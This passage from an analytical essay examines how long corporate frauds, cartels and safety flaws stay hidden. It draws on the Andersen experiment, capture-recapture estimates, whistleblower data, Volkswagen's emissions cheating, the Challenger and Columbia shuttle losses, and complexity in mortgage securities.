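The bias reverses if the frauds differ in how readily they end by themselves. Suppose overseers detect every fraud at a rate of 0.2 per year, while half the frauds end unnoticed at a rate of 0.8 per year and the other half at 0.05. Overseers then usually catch the long frauds but miss most of the short ones, which end too soon. The detected frauds average 3.4 years, while all 200 still average 2.5.

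Harrington and Wei proved both results for cartels and then simulated 81 combinations of rates that varied independently. In most combinations, the average duration of detected cartels was within 20% of the average for all cartels, and in the worst it was about 34% longer. The average for detected cases may therefore be a tolerable guide to the average for all cases, but it is still a poor guide to how quickly overseers detect them.

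The rates may also change as a case gets older, although a mixture of clumsy and careful frauds could by itself explain the declining rate in ACFE's survey. The false accounts that Beasley and colleagues studied differ from the model in another way. If the rates were constant, then given the mean duration of 31.4 months, 32% of the frauds should have lasted less than a year, but only 13% did. The study counted whole accounting periods, which may explain part of the gap.

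Finally, the model assumes that nobody detects a case after it has ended. A new finance director might discover that her predecessor falsified the accounts three years ago. Cartel members sometimes confess after their cartel has broken up, because competition authorities offer leniency to firms that do. Harrington and Wei show that if every collapsed cartel came to light this way, the detected cartels would be the whole population, so there would be no bias.

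### The Andersen experiment

The best-known estimate of how likely corporate fraud is to be detected comes from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, and all of them soon needed a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to look for old problems, as did journalists and the short sellers who profit when share prices fall. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this burst of scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

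Suppose 9% of companies are hiding a fraud, regardless of who audits them. Among Andersen's former clients every fraud comes out, so the researchers observe 9%. Among other companies, which face ordinary scrutiny, they observe 3%. Dividing 3% by 9% gives a detection likelihood of one third under ordinary scrutiny, and they don't need to know the 9% in advance.

They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because the frauds had already begun, the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. The researchers used four measures of misconduct, and their published totals and ratios imply the following counts:

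| Measure | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged frauds that an auditor exposed | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Restatements of accounts, except for clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |

The method depends on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to commit fraud. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998–2000, including statistical scores that predict manipulation, and found no significant sign of extra fraud among Andersen's clients. Andersen had more clients in utilities and fewer in banking, but leaving out one industry at a time made little difference to most of the estimates. The main exception was the estimate of 0.29, which rose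 to 0.59 without communications and transport companies. The 0.29 estimate is based on very few cases, and would have been 0.41 with five frauds among Andersen's former clients instead of seven.

The other assumption is that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. This is more plausible for false accounts than for other kinds of misconduct. One of the lawsuits in an earlier version of the data accused the auction house Sotheby's of failing to tell shareholders that its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's. A new auditor could check all of Sotheby's figures without discovering the price-fixing.

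Dyck and colleagues therefore preferred to combine the restatements with the frauds that auditors had exposed. This gave a detection likelihood of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Most of the combined cases were restatements, which need not involve fraud. The researchers acknowledged using the word "fraud" loosely, because the companies had settled the lawsuits and no court had established intent.

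They estimated that 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and early 2005, with an interval of 7% to 14%. About 3.4% were committing a fraud that later came to light, and they divided this figure by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are detected. Using 0.47, the estimate for shareholder lawsuits alone, would give 7%. The same method implies that 41% of large companies were misstating their accounts beyond clerical error, though many of the misstatements may have been minor.

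The experiment gave broadly similar results for smaller companies. The detection likelihood was 0.42 for restatements and 0.29 for shareholder lawsuits. Lawyers have less reason to sue a small company, so more of its misconduct may never reach a court.

### Is one third the share ever detected?

Dyck and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite establish their conclusion that two out of three corporate frauds go undetected. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* repeats that conclusion in its headline.

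Dyck and colleagues describe 33% as an upper bound on the share of frauds that normally come to light, partly because the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some frauds. If it exposed only 80% of them, the share that came to light at other companies falls to about 27%. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of the former clients followed their audit partner to a new firm. These partners might have been reluctant to expose errors they had approved. The companies in the comparison group also faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, so their detection rate was probably above normal.

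But the researchers stopped counting at the end of 2003, and some of the frauds at the other companies may have been detected later. In the two-rate model with a total rate of one half, only about 65% of eventual detections happen within the 25 months they studied. If a third of the hidden frauds were detected in that time, about half would be detected eventually. The average wait for detection would then be just under four years instead of six.

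Dyck and colleagues concluded that the scrutiny had exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had merely brought discoveries forward, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer cases than other companies in 2004–2006, but the researchers found no significant difference. The test was weak for the more serious measures, with only 46 SEC enforcement cases and 53 lawsuits in total, so it could have missed a modest shortfall.

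Six years is therefore a rough estimate. If detected frauds last two years on average, the confidence interval for the detection likelihood alone puts the average wait between 4.4 and 8.3 years. Researchers using other methods have estimated much lower likelihoods of detection. Dyck and colleagues cite a statistical model in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected, though the model covers milder misstatements as well as fraud.

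### Price-fixing cartels

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, whose members secretly agree on prices instead of competing. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated from the durations of American cartels that the authorities had at most a 13–17% chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. They reasoned that many short-lived cartels and few long-lived ones would suggest frequent detection.

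Other writers have often treated the yearly chance of catching a cartel as the share of cartels that the authorities ever catch. If the authorities had a 15% chance of catching each cartel every year, and no cartel broke up by itself, they would catch about 80% of them within ten years.

The figure is also too high as an estimate of the detection hazard. Cartels often collapse because a member cheats or the market changes, and durations cannot distinguish this from detection. In the terms of the two-rate model, Bryant and Eckard had estimated *d* + *e*. Harrington and Wei point out that the chance of detection equals that total only if cartels never collapse by themselves. (Harrington admits to having made the mistake himself in an earlier paper.)

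Peter Ormosi avoided using durations by borrowing a method from ecology called capture-recapture. Suppose an ecologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 60 fish, and 12 of them have marks. She has caught 12% of the marked fish again, so the 60 are probably about 12% of all the fish in the lake, which should contain about 500. This works only if no fish have died or arrived in the meantime and the marked ones are as easy to catch as the rest.

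A competition authority marks a firm by catching it in a cartel. Ormosi used 110 European Commission cases involving 492 firms, 94 of them repeat offenders, in the working-paper version of *A tip of the iceberg?* (2011). Firms can leave the population, unlike the fish in the simple example, so he used a more flexible version of the method. If the Commission caught a firm in 1990 and again in 1996, the firm must still have been catchable in the years between. A firm caught only once might have stopped colluding, closed or learned to hide better. Ormosi estimated the chance of capture and the chance of remaining catchable together, choosing the values that best fit the whole pattern of captures.

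An earlier version of Ormosi's cartel study found that the chance of capture was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. Only 29% of firms remained catchable in the year after a capture, compared with 88% in other years, so most firms that the Commission caught either stopped colluding or became much better at hiding it. The published version, *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2014), also concludes that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of cartels.

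This is again a yearly rate, not the share ever caught. Ormosi treats it as an upper bound because firms that the Commission has never caught are presumably harder to catch. But it could be too low, because a firm that behaved honestly for several years between two cartels counts as having escaped capture in each of those years, even though there was nothing to discover.

The cartel estimates provide only limited independent support for the Andersen result. They concern yearly rates, while Dyck and colleagues estimated a share of existing frauds. Both indicate that there can be many hidden cases even when authorities are actively looking for them.

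### Problems that never become cases

Lists of failures also leave out most of the problems that overseers catch in time. Suppose a regulator finds 95 of every 100 design flaws within a month, before they hurt anyone. The other five remain hidden for six years and cause accidents. Historians will write about the five and report an average delay of six years, although the average for all 100 flaws is at most about four and a half months.

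Something similar happens with software, where very few of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz catches reach the public list of vulnerabilities. With cartels, the largest successes may come from preventing them from forming. Using cautious assumptions in a simulation, Davies and Ormosi estimated that deterrence removes at least twice as much harm as detection does. They also estimated that undetected cartels cause at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so averages that included the successes would still leave out the hidden failures.

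Airline safety in the United States has an unusually good record of this kind. A commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. According to Fortune (2018), no passenger then died in an accident on an American airline until April 2018, when an engine exploded on a Southwest Airlines flight and debris broke a window. (The record covers American airlines, not American airports. My9NJ's *Deaths on airliners have been trending downward for years* (2018) notes that a South Korean airliner crashed in San Francisco in 2013, killing three passengers.)

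A study of fatal accidents would reveal almost nothing about these nine years, but airlines and regulators were dealing with problems throughout. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees can report hazards and their own mistakes. AviationPros' *Looking for the Big ASAP Success Story* counts about 220,000 reports in the four years from October 2008. Some airlines also analyse data recorded on ordinary flights, which can reveal a risky pattern before it causes an accident. By 2022, 62 of 94 American air carriers used the reporting programme and 33 analysed flight data this way, according to FAA (2022).

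It is hard to estimate from these numbers how many disasters were prevented. NASA runs a separate reporting system for all of aviation. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) says the system's officials expected to issue about 243 safety alerts that year, roughly one for every 400 reports. Some of those alerts may have prevented a crash, but many probably concerned hazards that would never have caused one. Better engines, better training and luck also helped keep passengers alive.

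An excellent accident record doesn't rule out a dangerous hidden flaw. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) warns that fatal accidents on major airlines are too rare to give timely feedback on the risks of new equipment. American airlines were flying the 737 MAX by the end of 2017, and none of their MAX planes crashed, even though the plane's MCAS flight-control software relied on a single sensor.

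## Who uncovers hidden problems, and what shortens the delay?

Airlines learn about many hazards from their own pilots and mechanics. Frauds also tend to be discovered because an employee, customer or supplier reports them, while outside auditors find comparatively few. It is much harder to show which of these routes shortens the delay.

### Who exposes fraud at large companies

The three economists behind the Andersen experiment had earlier studied who exposes corporate fraud. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996–2004. They kept those against American companies with assets of at least $750 million, then dropped suits that were dismissed, were settled for less than $3 million, or did not concern fraud by managers, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read roughly 800 news articles on each one to find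 out who had initiated its exposure.

In 64 cases (30%), the company's own managers or board had revealed the problem. Outsiders or ordinary employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Median duration of the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 1.4 years |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 1.2 years |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 0.8 years |
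| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 1.2 years |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 1.3 years |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 1.7 years |
| SEC | 10 | 7% | 1.9 years |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 1.1 years |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 1.2 years |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2.4 years |

Auditors and the SEC, the overseers most directly responsible for company accounts, together exposed 26 frauds, as many as employees did. Journalists tended to expose larger frauds, so the media's share rose to 24% when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

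Some of these attributions are debatable. For Enron, the researchers credited Jonathan Weil's newspaper article rather than Sherron Watkins, though the article raised suspicions without naming the actual problem. The short sellers' total is also partly a guess. The researchers had direct evidence in only five cases and added 17 others because short selling had been unusually heavy in the three months before the fraud came out. They had originally credited ten of those 17 to the company itself.

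The sample also leaves out any fraud that a board stopped before it led to a lawsuit, so boards may do better than the 30% suggests.

### Insiders who know

An employee who helps prepare false accounts can report the fraud without investigating anything, so it could in principle be exposed in its first week. Most of the delay is the time it takes for such an employee to speak up.

Dyck and colleagues tested whether access to information mattered by treating each case as one that any of the ten groups in the table could have exposed. Groups that relied mostly on inside information (employees and auditors) were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than the others, a large difference given that an average group would expose 10% of cases. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to larger frauds, perhaps because outsiders have more to gain from investigating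 them.

Employees have good reasons to keep quiet. More than a third of employees who exposed a fraud hid their identity. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. An engineer who spoke up at Northeast Utilities said that if he had it to do over again, he wouldn't. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors when another outsider or an employee exposed it.

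Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. Employees in health care have a better chance of a reward because the government pays for much of American health care. They exposed 41% of the frauds in their industry, while employees in other industries exposed 14%. The gap remained after accounting for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Weak lawsuits were no more common in health care, so the rewards do not seem to have led to many false accusations. But the percentages imply only about 20 health-care cases, and three successful claimants received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, far more than most employees could expect.

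Legal protection for whistleblowers had less visible effect. Congress strengthened it in 2002, but the share of frauds that employees exposed then fell from 18% to 13%. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, after changes that included new auditing rules, the collapse of Andersen and a ban on some consulting work for audit clients. Employees may have exposed as many frauds as before and lost share only because auditors were exposing more.

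### Tips, audits and monitoring

In ACFE's 2026 survey, which mostly covers thefts from employers, tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Internal auditors found 15% of the frauds, and managers reviewing the work found 13%.

External auditors found only about 2% of the frauds, although 83% of the organisations had an external audit of their accounts. This does not necessarily mean the audits were poor, because an audit of a large company's accounts is not designed to find a $50,000 theft.

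| How the employer found out | Median duration of the fraud |
|---|---|
| Police told the employer | 24 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Confession | 14 months |
| Tip, internal audit, management review, examination of documents, or accident | 12 months |
| Reconciling accounts | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 6 months |

ACFE suggests that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, with a median of six months rather than 24. But each median covers only the frauds that the method caught. Suppose a shop's cameras catch nine dishonest cashiers after six months each but miss a tenth cashier, whose thefts the police discover two years later. The cameras' median is six months, and the case they missed counts only toward the police's median.

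Analysts, auditors and the SEC also expose different kinds of fraud. In the sample of large companies, analysts exposed frauds after a median of 0.8 years and auditors after 1.7. All the SEC's cases and 88% of the auditors' involved false or questionable accounts, compared with 43% of the analysts'. In most of the other cases, a company had withheld bad news or made misleading forecasts. Analysts may have been faster simply because they exposed the kinds of fraud that don't last long.

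### Does a hotline make the difference?

ACFE reports that frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud, and 17 months at those without one. (Elsewhere in the report, the figures are 12 and 17.) CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* presents the comparison as evidence that hotlines can reduce the severity of fraud. In its own summary, ACFE says only that controls are "associated with" lower losses and quicker detection.

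Organisations with hotlines differ from the rest in other ways. About 85% of those with at least 100 employees had one, compared with 24% of smaller ones. Suppose hotlines make no difference at all, but frauds last an average of 20 months at small firms and 10 at large ones. If 200 frauds occur at small firms and 800 at large ones, the results are:

| | Frauds at small firms | Frauds at large firms | Average duration |
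|---|---|---|---|
| With a hotline | 48 | 680 | 10.7 months |
| Without a hotline | 152 | 120 | 15.6 months |

The useless hotline appears to shorten the delay by five months. A real difference between small and large firms might be much less than tenfold or even twofold, but size is only one possible explanation for the apparent effect. A company with a hotline probably also has better records and managers who worry more about fraud.

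Frauds typically went undetected for 12 months at organizations with a code of conduct and 18 months at those without one, about the same difference as for hotlines. A code can't detect fraud itself, so at least some of that gap must come from the kind of organization that writes one or from its other controls. Surprise audits can find fraud directly, and the difference was larger, eight months against 16, but it may also partly reflect the kind of organization that uses them or its other controls.

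The comparison could also make a hotline look worse than it is. If a new hotline prompts someone to report an eight-year-old fraud that would otherwise never have come out, the average duration of the company's detected frauds goes up.

A company with 200 shops could get better evidence by introducing a hotline in 100 of them, chosen at random, and comparing the number and age of the frauds it finds there with those it finds in the other 100. None of the figures above comes from a test like that. Still, hotlines are cheap, and tips expose so many frauds that a hotline is probably worth having even if it shortens the delay by much less than six months.

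### Outsiders who profit from bad news

A short seller borrows 1,000 shares in a company, sells them at $50 each and hopes to buy them back for less. If an accounting fraud is exposed and the price falls to $10, she makes $40,000 before fees. But if the price first rises to $90, she is down $40,000 and may have to buy the shares back at a loss, even though she was right about the accounts. She therefore has a reason to look for fraud and to make sure it is exposed soon.

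In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), Karpoff and Lou studied companies that had misrepresented their finances. Short selling rose steadily above its expected level during the 19 months before the misconduct became public, especially in severe cases. The misconduct also came to light sooner when there was more short selling. Short sellers may have helped expose it, but they may also have picked companies that were about to be exposed anyway.

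Short selling can work as a warning only if other people can tell why the sellers expect the price to fall. The reason might be false accounts or just a poor product. Dyck and colleagues thought short sellers had little incentive to identify themselves, since companies might sue them or cut off their access to information. Some now publish their accusations. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (2026) found that public statements were a critical part of these campaigns and that the target's shares fell by about 7% relative to their expected performance. It found no evidence that the statements were manipulative, but a fall in the share price doesn't prove that an accusation was true.

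Madoff's firm was private, so the traders who suspected him could not short its shares and had no comparable way to profit from proving he was a fraud.

### Testing what comes out: Volkswagen

An overseer who cannot understand how something works may still be able to measure what it does. A small group of engineers exposed Volkswagen's diesel fraud this way, without reading any of the company's software.

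In 2008 Volkswagen began selling a new generation of diesel cars in the United States, which had strict limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that contribute to smog. To check a model, regulators run it on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The wheels turn, but nobody moves the steering wheel. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

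In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The group expected clean results that it could use to argue for stricter standards in Europe. The engineers attached portable equipment to the exhaust pipes of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, and drove them in cities, on motorways and in the hills. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

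The engineers needed a car, the right equipment and a legal limit to compare with their results, but not Volkswagen's cooperation. The project cost well under $100,000.

Researchers who had measured high emissions from Volkswagen diesels on the road published their results in May 2014 without accusing the company of cheating. The emissions could have had an innocent cause, such as a faulty part or a steep hill, and European researchers had already found that many makers' diesels were dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled the American cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained why road and laboratory results differed. The company admitted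 the deception in early September 2015, and the EPA made the case public on 18 September. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

The fraud lasted about seven years in the United States. If the May 2014 report counts as the first specific warning, nearly six of those years passed before it and about 16 months after. Under a stricter standard, which requires a warning to identify the software, almost the whole delay came before the first warning.

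Regulators could have caught Volkswagen sooner with existing technology. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled American government claims that their engines polluted more on the highway than in the official test. Regulators afterwards used road measurements mainly for trucks, while for cars they kept relying on a laboratory test whose conditions the manufacturer knew in advance.

Measuring results can expose a hidden problem only if someone knows what a good result looks like and the problem appears during the measurement. Testers who fuzz software may not know what the correct output is, and test flights of a 737 MAX with working sensors would not have triggered the problem.

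### Collapse, accident and a change of staff

Some frauds end because the fraudster runs out of money or somebody else takes over the books. Dyck and colleagues found that in most of the 64 cases that companies revealed themselves, the disclosure followed a change of management or a crisis that forced a restructuring. A new finance director has little reason to defend her predecessor's figures, and she may want to reveal any losses before people blame her for them.

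When frauds end this way, how long they last depends on events that have little to do with oversight, such as whether the finance director leaves for a better job after two years or after ten.

Employers can arrange a small change of staff by requiring holidays or rotating people between jobs. Suppose a bookkeeper pays an invented supplier every Friday and handles any questions herself. If she has to take two weeks' holiday, her replacement will see an invoice from a company nobody in the office has heard of. Only 27% of the organisations in ACFE's survey had such a policy. Frauds at those organisations lasted a median of eight months, compared with 12 elsewhere, though this comparison has the same weaknesses as the one for hotlines. Among fraudsters who had refused to take holidays, the median was at least 18 months.

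## Were the problems invisible, or seen and not acted on?

In all four main cases, somebody had identified at least part of the problem months or years before an overseer accepted it. In other cases, enforced holidays can expose frauds that nobody else in the office has noticed. The table uses the dates given earlier, with a range where people disagree.

| Problem | Onset | First specific warning | Did it reach the overseer? | Recognition | Warning lag | Response lag |
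|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron: Chewco | November 1997 | Late October 2001 | Yes, the board had asked for a briefing | November 2001 | 4 years | About 2 weeks |
| Enron: Raptors | April 2000 | September 2000 or August 2001 | The memo of 2000 did not; the letter of 2001 reached the chairman | February 2002 | 4 months to 1 year 4 months | 5 months to 1 year 5 months |
| Madoff | Early 1970s to 1992 | May 2000 or October 2005 | Yes, the SEC | December 2008 | 8 to 33 years | 3 to 8½ years |
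| Mortgage securities: ratings | 1998 to January 2007 | No clear candidate | – | July 2007 | 6 months to 9 years for both lags together | – |
| Mortgage securities: false loan information | Early 2003 at the latest | 2003, about one lender | Yes, bank regulators | Early 2008 | Under a year, counted from 2003 | 4 to 5 years |
| 737 MAX | November 2012 to March 2017 | December 2015 or June 2016 | No | November 2018 | None to 3 years 7 months | 1 year 8 months to 2 years 11 months |

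Only Chewco stayed hidden until shortly before Enron collapsed, and Enron conceded the error about two weeks after somebody checked the papers. The SEC and the bank regulators had specific warnings for at least three years. The FAA's case is in between, because Boeing's staff had identified the weakness in MCAS but their warning did not reach the FAA.

The ratings are harder to classify. Many people knew that a fall in house prices would cause heavy losses, but most of them thought a nationwide fall was unlikely, so it is unclear who first identified the error.

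### Three possible explanations

Suppose a town owns an old dam, and every spring an engineer reports how much water seeps through it. Ten years ago the figure was 10 litres a minute, and now it is 16. The council does nothing and the dam fails. Perhaps the councillors didn't know what 16 litres a minute meant. Perhaps they knew, but repairs would have cost £3 million and there was an election in May. Or perhaps the dam had held for so many years as the figure rose that everyone, including the engineer, thought a small rise each spring was normal.

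The council's minutes might look much the same in all three cases, but the explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right | What should shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers could not understand the work | Harder work has longer delays, and experts notice problems sooner than generalists | More expertise |
| Overseers had reasons not to look | Even experts leave easy checks undone, until their incentives change | Overseers who do not lose by finding bad news |
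| People came to see the warning signs as normal | Staff record the signs openly and decide each time that the risk is acceptable | Limits set in advance, or newcomers who have not got used to the signs |

The decisive check in the Madoff case was a letter to the share depository, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the fraud was missed. It also doesn't explain Andersen's approval of the Raptors, which its accountants understood well enough to help design. Andersen had reasons not to object, including its fees. The banks that bought mortgages Clayton had rejected also had a reason, because they could sell the loans on. The SEC's staff had much less to gain from leaving Madoff alone. Kotz found no improper influence, although one supervisor apparently worried about a lawsuit.

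A warning can also fail because different people hold different parts of the information. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* cites the Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, where nobody had enough information to see the whole problem. Boeing had a similar difficulty with MCAS. More expertise would not necessarily have helped unless it was somebody's job to combine the information.

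### How a warning sign becomes normal

Barry Turner based his idea of an incubation period on public inquiries into three disasters, and developed it in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions based on them. During the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, sometimes for years, until one of them sets off a disaster and people see what the earlier ones meant.

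*Barry Turner* reproduces Turner's reasons why people overlook such events. These include rigid beliefs, a reluctance to fear the worst, and disregard for complaints from outsiders. People can also be distracted by what he called a decoy, a problem that draws attention away from a bigger one. In the Madoff case, front-running was a decoy, and Markopolos was an outsider whose complaint an examiner attributed to the hope of a reward. Turner also noted that powerful organisations can decide which hazards officially count, so his account allows for motives as well as mistakes.

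The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, popularized the phrase "normalization of deviance".

Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion. A flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one and convinced the engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in conditions so unusual that the engineers did not expect it to recur, while other damage happened so regularly that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

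NASA held a formal, adversarial review before each launch, and it was open to all. But the senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for the analysis, so they kept approving the conclusion that the erosion was safe. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that the way the organisation passes information upwards hides how serious the problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA's internal safety staff could not run independent tests and relied for their funding on the agency they were checking.

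The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if each launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of losing the shuttle, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38%.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a piece of foam insulation. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had grown used to it in much the same way. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a similar piece and discounted foam as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

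NASA acted on clear dangers. It stopped flights to repair a cracked fuel duct, for instance. But its schedule and budget left no time or money to study thoroughly the ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan's explanation therefore includes pressure to launch, which makes it hard to separate normalisation from having reasons not to look.

Normalisation probably helps explain why Washington Mutual's regulator kept recording deficiencies without acting on them, and why General Motors treated stalling cars as an inconvenience. It explains the 737 MAX less well. Boeing's staff discounted the danger from a faulty sensor before the plane had carried any passengers, so they had no long record of harmless failures to reassure them.

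### Did complexity hide the risk in mortgage securities?

The most direct test of whether complexity hides problems comes from mortgage securities. In *Complexity in Structured Finance*, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019) examined whether securities from more complex deals defaulted more often and whether they paid investors more interest. If investors had understood the extra risk, they should have demanded higher interest.

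In a draft of their paper, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) measured each deal's complexity with an index that combined five counts: the groups of loans, the securities made from them, the total pages in the prospectus, the pages about the loans, and the pages about who got paid when. The average deal had 16 securities and a prospectus of 147 pages. The most complex had 68 securities and 391 pages.

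By August 2013, 37% of the AAA securities in the sample had defaulted. This is compatible with the small average losses that Ospina and Uhlig found, because the researchers counted any loss of principal, or a fall to a very low rating, as a default. A one-standard-deviation increase in complexity, roughly the step from an average deal to one more complex than five in six, raised the chance of default by 6.2 percentage points, which is 17% above the average rate (18% in the published version).

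Investors received no extra interest for this risk. Across all ratings, securities paid about 0.01 percentage points less interest for each standard deviation increase in complexity, or $100 a year on a $1 million holding, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet investors had noticed other risks. Among securities with the same rating, those that paid more interest defaulted more often.

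Worse mortgages explain very little of the difference. When Ghent and colleagues allowed for how many of the underlying loans ended in foreclosure, the effect on AAA securities fell only from 6.2 points to 6.1. They suspect complicated payment rules let cash go to junior investors in the early years, which left senior investors with less protection. They cite a report about a company that collected mortgage payments and also owned the most junior tranche. It reportedly changed the terms of overdue loans so they counted as up to date, which released millions of dollars to its own tranche.

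The ratings do not seem to have reflected the risk either. Ghent and colleagues found no evidence that the rating agencies understood it, and in an earlier version of the paper, Valkanov and Ghent (2014) reported that the agencies had been more lenient with complex deals.

This is good evidence that complexity hid risk from professional investors, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't understand the deals. The researchers acknowledge that an investor who expects house prices to keep rising has little reason to pay somebody to read 391 pages. Complexity was also a fairly small part of what went wrong, since even at average complexity more than a third of the AAA securities defaulted. The study left out CDOs, which were even harder to understand, and it measured defaults, not how long anyone took to notice the risk.

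### Do complicated frauds last longer?

In *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation*, Black, Nilsson and colleagues (2018) examined 191 cases in which the SEC had alleged accounting fraud. The false statements covered 7.5 quarters on average. The more areas of the accounts a fraud affected, the less likely it was to end in any given quarter.

That could mean that complicated frauds are harder to detect, or that frauds become more complicated the longer they last. A sales director who invents orders in March may need to invent stock records by December, and by the following year someone will ask why the customers have not paid.

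The same study has other evidence against difficulty of detection as the main cause. Frauds did not last significantly longer at companies with a high share of "soft" assets, meaning anything other than cash, property and equipment. Managers have more discretion in valuing these assets, so outsiders should find them harder to check. Planning seems to have mattered more. Frauds that began in the first quarter of the financial year, which gave managers the most time before the annual audit, lasted over five quarters longer than the others.

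Some of the useful information was visible in audit reports. Auditors sometimes add a remark to a clean opinion, typically about something routine, such as a change in accounting standards. When the sixth quarter of a typical fraud was also the end of the financial year, the estimated chance that the fraud would end that quarter was 38% if the audit report had such a remark and 17% if it did not. Black and colleagues think these remarks prompt other people to look more closely. Auditors may also be more likely to add them when a company is already in trouble.

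Black and colleagues counted only the periods with false accounts. In *The Timeliness of Restatement Disclosures and Financial Reporting Credibility*, Hirschey, Smith and Wilson (2015) measured the time from the end of the false period to the company's announcement that it would correct its accounts. This time was shorter at companies with independent boards, large audit firms and more analysts following them. Neither the size of the correction nor whether it raised or lowered profits made a clear difference. That suggests the quality of the checking matters more than the nature of the error, though the size of an error does not show how complicated it was.

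None of these studies tests whether hard-to-read accounts delay discovery, and undiscovered cases would complicate any test, a problem that *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements* addresses. If 10 of 100 simple companies and 20 of 100 complex ones misstate their accounts, and auditors catch eight in each group, the two groups will look equally honest. But auditors will have missed two cases among the simple companies and 12 among the complex ones.

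Opacity probably does lengthen delays, but the evidence that deliberate concealment lengthens them is stronger.

### Hindsight and false alarms

After a disaster, investigators search the files for warnings and usually find some. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner* that investigations examine the systems that failed but not similar ones that didn't. Turner also cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

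Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 companies and 1% of them have a serious hidden problem. Somebody raises an alarm about 80% of the companies with a problem, but also about 10% of the sound ones. The regulator receives 80 true alarms and 990 false ones, so an official who assumes that any particular alarm is false will be right 93% of the time. The proportion depends heavily on how common the problem is:

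| Companies with a serious problem | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |

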